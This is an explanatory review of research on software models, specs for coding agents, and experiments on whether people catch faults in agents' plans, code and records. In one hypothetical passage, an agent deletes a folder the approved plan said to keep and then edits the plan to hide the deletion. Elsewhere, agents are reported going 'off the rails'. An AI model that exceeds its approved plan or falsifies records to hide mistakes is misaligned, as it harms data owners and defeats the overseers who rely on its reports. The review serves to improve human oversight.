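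For the Swedish study *Software Evolution Management*, Cicchetti, Ciccozzi and Carlson interviewed nine people at three large companies that build safety-critical software into other products. Generators produced some of the code, and programmers wrote some using the software models as blueprints. After some years, people stopped updating the models and changed only the code, so the models drifted from the code. One interviewee explained that "there is simply no time to do it."

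The companies coped by limiting change. They finished and froze the description at one level of detail before moving on to the next. Anyone who needed to depart from a frozen description had to file a change request. The companies also preferred adding new code to altering old code. They wanted a way to carry changes in the code back up to the software model, even if only as a warning that the two might no longer match.

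### How often people updated their descriptions

Interviews depend on memory, but a public code repository records every change to a file. In *The Quest for Open Source Projects that use UML*, Hebig, Ho Quang and colleagues searched about 1.24 million projects, a random tenth of those on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. UML diagrams often exist only as pictures, so the researchers trained a program to recognise them and then checked the pictures by hand. They found 21,316 UML files in 3,295 projects.

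Nobody had ever updated 18,867 (89 per cent) of those files. However, more than half of the files came from 21 projects, one of which held over 6,000 files that a program had probably generated for tests. In the other projects, people had updated about 19 per cent of the files at least once. 26 per cent of projects had updated at least one UML file.

Most projects added all their UML files within a single day. In the median project, the period from the first UML file to the last addition or update covered 5.8 per cent of commits (recorded sets of changes). Fewer than a tenth of projects worked on UML for nearly their whole history.

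These figures show how often diagrams were left untouched, but some of those diagrams may still have been accurate, since the researchers didn't compare them with the code. Hebig and colleagues suggest that developers may have drawn a first plan and followed it, or tried UML once and dropped it. Some file paths contained words like "Assignment", which suggests student work that nobody would maintain. The search left out diagrams inside PDF, Word and PowerPoint files, and open-source projects may differ from commercial ones. In *An extensive dataset of UML models in GitHub* (2017), Robles, Ho Quang and Hebig later searched all 12 million projects and found over 93,000 diagrams in about 24,000 of them, so UML remained rare there.

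Written documentation also went out of date, but engineers thought it could still be useful. *How Software Engineers Use Documentation* (Lethbridge, Singer and Forward, 2003) combined three studies: interviews with engineers at 13 sites, observations of engineers at a large telecommunications company, and a survey of 48 people in the software industry. In the survey, 68 per cent agreed at least somewhat that documentation is always out of date, but 81 per cent agreed that it can be useful even so. Engineers who updated documents usually did so weeks after changing the code.

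The researchers also asked how accurate each type of document was and how often people consulted it. The correlation between the two was 0.67 for test documents, 0.58 for low-level designs and only 0.03 for specifications. Lethbridge and colleagues infer that accuracy matters more the closer a document is to the code. There were too few respondents for the middling values to mean much, but the gap between tests and specifications is large. A description of how a feature should work may stay helpful long after the feature's details have changed.

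Engineers did keep test cases, short code comments and bug tracker notes up to date. These are small and close to the work, and tests have the added advantage that an outdated one tends to fail when somebody runs it. Engineers also updated documents continually when that was part of completing a change request. Lethbridge and colleagues concluded that engineers neglected other documents because they had decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that the effort wasn't worthwhile, not because they were lazy.

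Engineers' accounts of their work could differ from what they did. At the telecommunications company, observers logged 357 events and saw an engineer consult documentation in only 12. Most of the other studies rely on self-reports.

### Why generating the code worked better

None of these studies counted how often software models went out of date under each arrangement. Still, generating code from the model produced the most convincing long-term successes. The studies suggest this is because developers who can change the program only through the software model have to keep it up to date. A mistake in the model also becomes a mistake in the product, where somebody is likely to notice it. When the software model sits beside hand-written code, the program works just as well if nobody updates the model.

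This advantage lasts only while people leave the generated code alone. Developers who edited it by hand again had two versions to reconcile, which is the round-trip problem. They had reason to edit it, since in a 2002 survey by BZ Research, which Petre cites, none of the 226 developers considered code from software models ready for production. In the interviews about tools, which began seven years later, the quality of generated code still came up more than any other technical subject. Fitting generated code into older programs also took effort, although the Lancaster group found, in Petre's summary, that the gains from generation tended to outweigh those losses.

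Generation may also have succeeded partly because of where companies tried it. Makers of cars and printers write similar software again and again and employ people who know the subject well. The three people in Petre's study who generated code all worked on product lines or embedded software. One global consultancy had used MDE successfully many times with clients in specialised fields but thought it too unlikely to work for its own software. Almost any description is easier to write when the task is narrow and familiar, so the generator may explain only part of the success. Recruitment also skews the comparison, because most accounts of successful generation come from people who volunteered to talk about MDE.

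Software models separate from the code could also succeed if nobody tried to keep them for long. Petre's selective users got what they wanted from a sketch and threw it away. One of them found UML especially useful in international teams, where it helped people with limited command of a shared language settle ambiguities. Detailed models that a company meant to maintain for years, but that nothing depended on, fared worst.

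### What carries over to agents

Agents remove several obstacles that held MDE back. Böckeler points out that ordinary language makes a special notation and generator unnecessary. One company in the Lancaster study had to retrain hundreds of programmers for MDE, and many of them never got used to abstract thinking. An agent can also draft a plan in minutes and rewrite it after each change to the code, which addresses the Swedish engineers' lack of time. In 2003, Lethbridge and colleagues hoped for documentation that was easier to update, perhaps partly automatically, and agents now make that possible.

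Writing a plan in ordinary language only partly helps people read it. The clients who refused to sign had trouble with the amount of detail as well as the notation, and forty pages of plain English would contain just as much detail. Agents can make the problem worse by writing plans quickly. If an agent produces six plans an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, that person spends the whole hour checking.

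Having an agent write the plan saves effort, but may also remove some of the benefit. The developers who sorted their system into simple and complex parts understood it better because they did the sorting themselves. A person who approves an agent's plan hasn't done that thinking, and may learn less from reading a finished plan than from writing a rough one. The Lancaster interviews can't settle this, since everyone in them worked before such agents existed, but they give some reason to doubt that a plan is as useful when someone else writes it.

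Easy updating is dangerous when the plan and the work disagree, because the agent can change the plan to match its mistake. In the cloud storage example, the approved plan was to leave exports-old alone. Suppose the agent deletes the folder anyway, then adds it to the plan's list of folders to delete. The plan and the storage now match, and the only written evidence of the mistake is gone. An engineer in 2003 would probably have left the old document as it was, and it would still have recorded what people wanted. One engineer told Lethbridge and colleagues that documentation was good for understanding "how the feature is really intended to work". This is a reason to keep the approved version of an agent's plan unchanged and list later departures separately, as a reflexion model does, for a person to judge.

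The evidence that documents become outdated over years applies to specifications that a team keeps and returns to. It applies little to short-lived plans, which are more like the diagrams of Petre's selective users. The greater worry with short-lived plans is that the implementation will drift from the plan. MDE offers almost no evidence about this, because its generators followed fixed rules.

The findings about organisations probably carry over best to agents' plans, because they concern people rather than notation. Developers got around a tool that managers had imposed, and drew diagrams for auditors after the design was finished. They kept up the things that took little effort and had an obvious use. A company that makes agents' plans compulsory should expect some employees to approve them without reading them. Employees would be more likely to read a plan that was also useful to them,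 for instance because it supplied the tests that the finished work has to pass.

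## Field studies of specifications written for coding agents

In *spec-driven development*, a developer and an agent write a spec, and the agent then works from it. Microsoft's *Engineering the Frontier Firm*, an account of the company's own practice, describes teams that base all development on a "living specification". Software models in industry often failed because people stopped updating them or never read them closely. Researchers have begun to check whether the same happens to specs, but the evidence is still thin. In *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026) knew of no peer-reviewed study that had measured what the practice does for teams.

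### The SpecMine study

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. The researchers interviewed 21 practitioners between May and September 2026. Eight had built and released their own spec tool, and the other 13 were users. The researchers treated the makers' accounts as the recommended practice and compared them with what users did. They also analysed 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. The interviewees were volunteers and the Reddit posts and comments were popular ones, so the people in both samples probably care more about specs than most programmers do.

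To see what people did, the team searched GitHub in July 2026 for files named spec.md or specs.md. The resulting corpus, SpecMine, has 470,795 spec files from 73,030 repositories, and 92 per cent of the files date from 2026. Kiro uses different file names, so the team searched for its files separately and added 32,972 requirements documents. Many of these repositories held homework, copied templates or abandoned experiments, so the team used five filters to remove them.

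| Filter, applied in order | Repositories left | Specs left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,300 | 503,767 |
| A known spec tool produced the file | 48,732 | 396,818 |
| At least ten stars (bookmarks from GitHub users) | 1,446 | 50,858 |
| Public, not archived, not a copy of another project | 1,444 | 50,836 |
| Recognised open-source licence | 1,031 | 42,813 |
| At least ten commits that touch specs | 266 | 36,890 |

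One tool, OpenSpec, produced 78.4 per cent of the files in the final sample, although Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit each appear in more repositories overall. OpenSpec projects passed the filters far more often, with 165 remaining, against 71 for Spec Kit and 13 for Kiro. OpenSpec also creates many files because it writes a new spec for every change to the software and archives that spec when the change is complete. Archived changes alone make up 19,067 files, just over half the sample. Percentages of files therefore depend heavily on how OpenSpec organises its folders and are not percentages of developers.

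### What the specs contain and how often they change

Most of the tool makers wanted specs to cover what the software should do and a separate document to cover how to build it. OpenSpec and Spec Kit also advise users to separate the two. To see whether people followed this advice, Agarwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to label 1,000 of the specs. They estimate that 77.6 per cent of specs contain implementation detail and that in 58.2 per cent it fills a section or more. Three-quarters of the specs with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. The model had to support each label with a quotation, and 98.3 per cent of the quotations about content matched the documents, though it may still have misjudged what a passage meant.

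Putting implementation detail in a spec leaves fewer choices to the agent and lets readers object to the choices made. One interviewee's team added such detail wherever they expected the agent to do badly. But it also makes the spec longer, and class names and library versions can change even when the program's behaviour doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a detailed spec goes out of date sooner, a drawback none of their interviewees mentioned.

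People also chose which work needed a spec. An estimated 82 per cent of the specs describe new features. Eight interviewees decided mainly by the size or complexity of the task, while seven decided by its risk or uncertainty. Risk is the better guide for oversight. In the cloud storage example, deleting the finance department's invoices takes one short command, so a rule based on size would not require a plan for it.

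Most files (81.5 per cent) have only one recorded commit, which means they show no revision after the first version. This resembles the earlier finding that 89 per cent of UML files on GitHub had never been updated, but the figure depends on the kind of spec. Among OpenSpec's archived changes, 95.4 per cent have one commit, but these describe finished work, so nobody would expect to revise them. OpenSpec's *capability specs* describe what a part of the system currently does and are meant to stay accurate. Of these, 47.4 per cent have one commit and 30.2 per cent have three or more.

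The study's figures also give the share for the whole sample without the archived changes:

(0.815 × 36,890 − 0.954 × 19,067) / (36,890 − 19,067) ≈ 0.67.

So about two-thirds of the remaining files have a single recorded commit.

Even this does not prove spec decay, because the recorded histories are incomplete. They break when somebody renames or moves a file, and OpenSpec moves every change spec when it archives it. A spec that a developer revised five times before then may appear to have one commit. Developers also "squash" several commits into one. On the other hand, a second commit may only correct a spelling mistake, and a spec with one commit is still accurate if the code has not changed either. To measure decay, researchers would have to find cases where the program's behaviour changed and the spec did not. Agarwal and colleagues leave that for future work.

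Practitioners disagreed about whether to keep specs current. Ten interviewees maintained living specs, six kept a growing record of changes, and three threw specs away after use. Böckeler noted in 2025 that tools often left this question vague or completely open, and Spec Kit's documentation did not cover the choice until June 2026.

### Who reads them

Agents drafted the specs for nearly all the interviewees, so people mainly supplied the intent and checked the draft. Of the 13 tool users, three read specs in full, six read them partly or skimmed them, and four left most of the reading to other agents. Of the eight tool makers, at least four read them in full. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this difference may come from the workplace rather than the role, because people who read specs in full typically worked where reviewing them was a team activity.

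Reading a spec carefully matters most when nobody checks the work afterwards. Ten interviewees approved a spec and then let agents carry it out with little supervision, relying on tests and automated reviewers. According to the study's participant lists, only three of the ten read specs in full. Three read them partly, three delegated the reading, and the study does not classify the tenth. This is a small group of volunteers, but it shows that people can approve a spec that nobody has read in full.

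The repositories contain few signs that anyone but the author read the specs. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3 per cent have one author, and in 63 per cent of the repositories only one person wrote or edited a spec. GitHub users can attach comments to particular lines of a proposed change. The researchers found 1,731 such comments on specs, and bots wrote 68.5 per cent of them. People wrote the other 545, mostly as replies, and started only 112 discussions. In 210 of the 266 repositories, nobody had commented on a spec in this way.

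These counts miss conversations in meetings or chat, and they may miss an early author if a file has lost its early history. They also cannot show whether anyone approved a spec before the agent started. An audit trail of the kind that *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) studies could show that. In a wider crawl, Agarwal and colleagues found 5,979 pull requests (changes that a developer submits for review) that touched a spec, and 81.2 per cent of them also changed code. A colleague who first sees the spec in a pull request that also changes code reads it after the agent has done at least some of the work.

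People skim partly because there is so much to read. One interviewee, whose agent produced "a thousand lines of changes in one operation", did not read them. Díaz and colleagues cite an industry report by Faros AI, covering more than 10,000 developers, in which AI use was associated with 98 per cent more merged pull requests and 91 per cent more time spent reviewing them.

Nearly all the interviewees checked the finished code mainly with tests, which agents also wrote. If one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and every test will pass. Eleven interviewees guarded against this by setting acceptance criteria, defining the tests or reviewing them. Two of them described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that human effort may be better spent on acceptance criteria than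 on line-by-line inspection of code. The comparison fits that advice, but people who feel confident about their checks do not necessarily have fewer defects.

### Implementation drift and spec decay

Fourteen of the 21 interviewees reported that specs and code had diverged. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens, using the example of a spec that sets login sessions to expire after 30 minutes. In implementation drift, the agent writes code that waits 60 minutes. In spec decay, the agent correctly writes 30, but the team later decides on 60 and changes only the code.

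In both cases the spec now has 30 minutes and the program waits 60, so a test that logs in, waits 45 minutes and expects the session to be closed will fail. Somebody should correct the code if the cause is drift, and the spec if it is decay. As with the conflicting timeouts in the program with three settings, a fixed rule about which side to trust would get one of the two cases wrong. The right correction depends on whether someone with the authority to do so chose 60 minutes. Neither number records that, but a support ticket or a dated approval might.

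Eight interviewees, seven of them tool users, described drift, and seven interviewees described decay. One of the eight complained that the agent "just goes off the rails" and did things nobody had asked for. Those who described drift tended to blame their instructions or the language model, and they wrote their unstated conventions into the files that agents read at the start of a session. Those who described decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specs, so they shortened the specs or linked them together. These accounts show that both problems occur with today's agents, but not how often.

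Current tools mostly look for drift. OpenSpec, for instance, has a command that compares finished work with the change it was meant to make. Agarwal and colleagues did not establish whether any tool kept checking after the work was complete. Interviewees who wanted later checks built their own, such as scheduled reviews by an agent. These were costly and sometimes unreliable, and one person's verification command worked about half the time.

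Later checks are harder because the relevant spec may not be the one the agent is working on. One interviewee warned that a small change "might be related to 10 other features", each with its own description. Vague wording also hides disagreements. If the spec had asked for sessions to expire "after a reasonable time", an agent could judge both 30 and 60 minutes consistent with it. Urgent repairs make specs more likely to go out of date, since people skip the spec when the product is broken and may never go back to it.

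An outdated spec can also do more damage than an outdated UML diagram did. *The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) points out that programmers could once leave old documentation beside the code and treat the code as the real description of the system. An agent that works from the spec can carry the error into new code. In the login example, an agent that later builds a phone app from the old spec would give it 30-minute sessions, and the two versions of the product would behave differently. The article is an argument rather than a field study, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Archived specs create a similar risk if an agent finds one and takes it for a current instruction.

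### Benefits, costs and a proposed experiment

Eighteen of the 21 interviewees thought specs made agents' work more reliable. They described less debugging and rework, and agents working on longer tasks with less supervision. But language models were improving over the same period, and the interviewees could not separate the two causes. One interviewee preferred direct prompting to detailed plans. In a few companies, specs also helped people outside the development team, such as a product owner who could finally see what the developers were doing.

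Writing specifications first shifted time and spending to the start of the work. One team on Reddit found that spec-driven work used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that vendors charge for) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". Others thought that less rework made up for the extra time and tokens. Several tool users found long specs from agents tiring to read, while some tool makers found a short spec less tiring than reviewing code.

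Some interviewees said that drafting a spec had made their intentions clearer, because the agent asked them questions and its draft exposed decisions they hadn't made. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may come from having to state the goal before handing over the work, and that the document itself may matter less. If so, any practice that makes people think first, including plan mode, should have a similar effect. A person who approves an agent's draft without reading it would miss most of the benefit.

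They propose an experiment with three conditions, using the same tasks and several versions of a language model. In the first, somebody writes a spec and the agent receives it. In the second, somebody writes a spec but the agent never sees it. In the third, there is no spec. The difference between the second and third conditions measures the effect of stating the goals, and the difference between the first and second measures the effect of giving the agent the spec. For example, if the agent scored 65, 62 and 50 out of 100 in the three conditions (invented numbers), stating the goals would account for 12 of the 15 points gained.

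The second condition is hard to run because a developer's clearer thinking can reach the agent only through prompts and corrections. If researchers gave every agent an identical prompt, they would remove the effect they wanted to measure. But if developers can write freely, they may retype most of the spec.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) reports a similar result for language models, from a small study its author ran on ten kinds of short programming task. Two strong models succeeded 59 per cent of the time when they wrote code directly, 92 per cent when they wrote a spec first, and 95 per cent when they only reasoned about difficult cases first. On easy tasks, then, thinking ahead produced nearly all the gain that one might have credited to the spec. The study concerns the model's preparation rather than the developer's, so it does not settle the question Agarwal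 and colleagues raise.

The same researcher tested whether an approved spec helps people find faults in finished code. Five experienced reviewers each examined two AI-written banking programs. They had the spec and design documents for one program, and only a description of the public functions for the other. The programs departed from the approved design in 11 and 10 places.

| Average per review | With the spec | Without it |
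|---|---|---|
| Share of the departures found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a named requirement | 81% | 0% |
| Time taken | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |

With the spec, reviewers found no more faults than without it and took almost twice as long, but they could explain which requirement a fault broke. Reviewers without the spec often could not tell whether the programmer had intended the behaviour. They had no list of requirements to cite, so their score for findings tied to a requirement had to be zero. InfoQ gives p = 0.043 for the differences in time and in findings tied to a requirement, but that value comes from an approximation. With five people, an exact two-sided version of the test cannot give a p-value below 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, even if all five change in the same direction. The study is too small to rule out a useful improvement in fault-finding.

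### Other studies and what they count as spec-driven

Larger studies exist, but they use different definitions of spec-driven development. *Does Spec-Driven Development Reduce Defects?* (Hill, 2026) analysed 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill looked for signs such as a linked issue (a tracked bug report or request), a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description. SpecMine instead counts files that spec tools create.

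The two definitions can classify the same work in opposite ways. A programmer who fixes a bug by hand and links the bug report shows one of Hill's signs without using an agent or a spec file. An agent that works from an OpenSpec document may produce a pull request whose description contains none of those signs. Hill's results therefore concern how well people document a change and cannot show what happens when an agent receives a spec. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat Hill's results as directly comparable with their own.

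Claudino, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development*, scored the specs, plans and task lists of 114 repositories from 0 to 3 on each of ten qualities, for a total of up to 30. Seven of the qualities, such as being unambiguous and verifiable, come from an international standard for software requirements. In two rounds of double-checking, the scorers gave identical marks at least 80 per cent of the time.

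Repositories in the top third spent 11.8 per cent of their commits on fixing bugs, compared with 20.4 per cent in the bottom third. Their code was also less complex, and a scanning tool found about half as many security weaknesses per thousand lines. The two groups had nearly the same number of bugs per thousand lines (0.235 and 0.248), although across all repositories higher scores went with slightly fewer bugs. The correlation between a repository's score and its share of bug-fix commits was −0.21, so the ranking by score accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the ranking by bug fixes.

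Even that may not be an effect of the specs. The top group had a median of 12.5 contributors and the bottom group had 3, and larger teams may both write better specs and have more time for their code. Since every repository in the sample had specs, the comparison also cannot show whether having specs is better than having none. Claudino and colleagues call the associations a source of hypotheses. Most of the 15 practitioners they interviewed supported each of the 40 writing practices in the framework. But when asked about links between requirements and code, one expected that "nobody will be interested in reading all the things that agents created".

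The quality of a spec's text does not show how much of the thinking came from a person. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects in which agents wrote both specs and code. The specs looked thorough, with 91 per cent covering what the students were building and why, and 86 per cent including acceptance criteria. But 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a spec had a median length of 120 words, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". Also, 14 per cent of the specs were committed with the code they describe. Some students may have written the spec first and committed it later with the code, but the commit history gives no evidence that anyone could have reviewed those specs before the code existed.

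## Experiments on whether people notice faults in an agent's plan

The cloud storage example uses an invented figure of 70 per cent for the chance that the manager notices the plan will delete the invoices. Field studies can't supply a real figure, because many people only skim specs and nobody counts the faults they miss. In an experiment, researchers know which plans are faulty and can ask people to judge each one.

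### An experiment with six everyday tasks

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI language model. The agent had to make two currency exchanges, repay a credit card, book a television repair, set some alarms, book flights and plan a trip to Japan. In a pilot, nine people rated the first three tasks as riskier than the others. Only the plans for those three tasks were faulty, so the experiment can't show whether people read more carefully when more is at stake. The tasks were simulated, and nobody's own money was at risk.

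The researchers varied people's involvement in planning and in execution separately, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Two groups could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before the agent started, while the other two had to use the agent's plan unchanged. One group from each pair approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, and the other accepted whatever it did. Everyone had a plan, so the experiment measures the effect of editing a plan rather than having one.

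He et al. graded each plan from 1 to 5, with a 5 for plans that covered every requirement in all necessary detail. Two groups edited plans, so some average grades after editing are given as ranges.

| Task | Grade as written | Grade after editing | Correct results: no involvement | Edited plan only | Checked actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
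| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing improved the currency plan and produced a few correct results where there had been none. It also lowered the average grade of the repair plan and of all three plans that had been correct. Correct plans already had the top grade, so editing could not raise their grades. Editing also made some results worse, with correct alarm settings falling from 95 to 75 per cent among people who didn't check the agent's actions. Across all six tasks, the groups' results did not differ significantly.

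Whether editing helps therefore depends on how many plans are faulty. Suppose a share f of plans resemble the currency plan and the rest resemble the alarm plan. People who only edit gain 10 points on the first kind and lose 20 on the second, so the gains and losses balance when 10f = 20(1 − f), or f = 2/3. People who also check each action gain 13 points and lose 7, which lowers that share to 35 per cent. These two tasks are the extremes, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, when an agent usually plans well, its user sees more good plans that editing could make worse than faulty plans it could improve.

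People did make an effort. Of the 121 who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Together they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and four others who produced more than three poor plans, so a less selective sample would probably do worse.

### Trust and plan quality

Editing didn't help people judge the plans either. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. They counted a judgement as calibrated if the person trusted a plan graded 5 or distrusted one graded lower. In all four groups, 50 or 51 per cent of judgements were calibrated. Half of the agent's original plans were correct, so someone who trusted them all without reading them would also have scored 50 per cent.

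The next table shows how many people trusted each plan, calculated from these scores. It covers the 63 people who neither edited plans nor checked actions.

| Task | Trusted the plan | Agent's result was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Currency exchanges | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Alarms | 94% | 95% |
| Flights | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

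Trust stayed between 79 and 94 per cent while the agent's success ranged from 0 to 98 per cent. On average, people trusted the faulty plans 86 per cent of the time and the correct ones 87 per cent.

Comparing trust with results also avoids a problem in the official score. People were asked about the outcome but scored against the plan's grade. Those who trusted the credit card plan were therefore marked wrong, even though the agent usually succeeded, and those who trusted the Japan plan were marked right, even though the agent nearly always failed. The credit card result is puzzling because, according to the paper's appendix, the fault in that plan prevents a correct result.

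He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they had a clear structure and mentioned most of what the task required, so they looked right at a glance. In the abstract, the researchers write that users can "easily mistrust" agents whose plans seem plausible, meaning that people trust them when they shouldn't. Across all the groups, the correlation between trust in a plan and its grade was only 0.06. Trust correlated more strongly, at −0.29, with how risky the person thought the task was.

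People who could edit plans had significantly less confidence in the planning, and those who checked actions had less confidence in the execution. Confidence in a plan correlated much more strongly with perceived risk (−0.53) than with the plan's grade (0.14), so low confidence was a weak sign that a plan was faulty. Editing and checking also made the work harder. Editing raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and checking significantly affected how people rated their effort and performance.

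### How hard the faults were to see

The faults in these plans were unusual. The currency plan listed both exchanges but put them under one main step. The software turned each main step into a single action, so the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, but someone who only compared the plan with the request would have found nothing wrong. The repair plan ended with an extra step that matched none of the agent's tools, and the credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number from its last five digits. People may be better at spotting faults that concern their own wishes, such as a wrong date.

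Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, asked 30 people to accept or reject plans for a small puzzle in which a robot with two grippers had to move balls between rooms. Participants had all the information they needed to judge the plans and earned a bonus for correct decisions. Each person judged two plans from a language model, one right and one wrong, and got 1.52 of the two correct on average. They averaged 1.76 out of two for a conventional planning program that was always right, so they accepted 88 per cent of its plans. If they accepted the language model's correct plans equally often, they rejected 64 per cent of its faulty ones (1.52 − 0.88 = 0.64) and accepted about a third.

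In another condition, people could choose a step and have the language model rewrite the plan from there. They then judged an average of 1.38 of two plans correctly. The drop was not significant, but there was no sign of a benefit. Trust was higher after a revision, but not significantly (an average of 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 without one). Chen and colleagues suspect that people expected the planner to correct itself and so read the new version less critically. People also judged plans better when they came with an explanation, but the explanation included whether the plan was correct, so this result is weak evidence that explanations help people judge plans for themselves.

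### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice faults in a coding agent's results, rather than its plans. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. Each person had the full list of requirements and could read, run and edit the agent's code. In two of the tasks, this code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

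People fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

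In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than run the required checks, but many of their tests could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program added up a gym member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again did not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a nonzero balance where there should have been zero. People produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 of them, and fixed the code in 26 of those 30. In two other cases, they fixed the defect without such a targeted test.

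These percentages don't transfer directly to plans. The defects varied in difficulty, and people fixed 75 per cent of them in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. A plan is also much shorter than a program, so it is easier to read in full. But the people who caught defects mostly did so by trying a case and looking at the output. Nobody can run a plan, so its reader has to imagine the output.

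### Errors in an agent's record

Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that lets users edit its plan, also keeps a record of its actions, with explanations and screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people find errors in this record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, so the results are exploratory.

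In the first study, participants could edit the plan before the agent began and then follow its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

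The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the list. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One believed the answer because the steps seemed "logical". Plans could mislead people in the same way, because a plan shows the process but not how well the agent carries it out.

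For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to the record. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the ordinary record. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. The improvement came entirely from the correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary record and none with the new display.

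When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. With so few people, the true size of either difference is very uncertain. One likely reason for the extra confidence is that the display put a green tick beside each requirement the agent reported as complete, even when the agent was wrong.

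### Displayed steps and trust

Showing people an agent's steps can raise their trust in it. In *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), 45 people recruited through a car company used a voice assistant in a mock-up car. The assistant either announced its planned steps and intermediate results as it worked or stayed silent until it gave a final answer. Each task took the same time in both conditions, either 26 or 45 seconds.

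People nevertheless perceived the assistant as faster when it announced its steps, by 1.01 standard deviations of the differences between the two conditions. On the same scale, trust rose by 0.38, ratings of the experience rose by 0.54, and perceived workload fell by 0.26. The fall in workload surprised the researchers, who had expected the updates to increase it.

Kirmayr and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study can't show whether the steps helped people catch mistakes. They scripted the assistant's replies in advance and told participants that the study was not about AI performance. Because of the script, the assistant was no more reliable when it announced its steps, so the extra trust did not reflect better work. The assistant always showed planned steps and results together, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the plan alone.

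This matters for the argument that users who have approved a plan can watch the agent less closely. In interviews, participants wanted detailed updates at first and fewer as the assistant proved reliable. That is sensible if the assistant is reliable, but a user who trusts it because of its updates may stop watching too early.

### Automation bias and cognitive forcing

*Automation bias* is psychologists' term for the tendency to defer to an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other information. Citing earlier research, including *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) by Parasuraman and Manzey, Dissanayake and colleagues note that people monitor a system less when it has been reliable. This would explain how someone can read a plan and still miss a fault. The reader starts from a finished answer and, if the last ten plans were fine, has little reason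 to look for faults in the eleventh.

In the programming experiment, people's attention may have faded quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people had a correct task in between, so the difference may not hold up in a larger study.

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before or while they receive the AI's help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To trust or to think* (2021) that this can reduce overreliance on AI. In the cloud storage example, the software could ask the manager to list the folders that other departments use before it shows the plan. If exports-old is on the list, its deletion will stand out. But the method relies on what people already know, so a manager who has never heard of the invoices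 won't list the folder.

None of the experiments with agents' plans tried this. In the experiment with everyday tasks, people saw the agent's finished plan first and could leave it unchanged. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

### Faults that a plan can show

Even a perfect reader can find only the faults that are in the plan, and the examples so far differ a good deal in what faults their plans contain.

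| Fault | Example | Can a reader see it in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted step | Deleting exports-old | Yes, with knowledge of what the folder holds |
| A missing step | Finding the full card number | Yes, with knowledge of what the agent needs |
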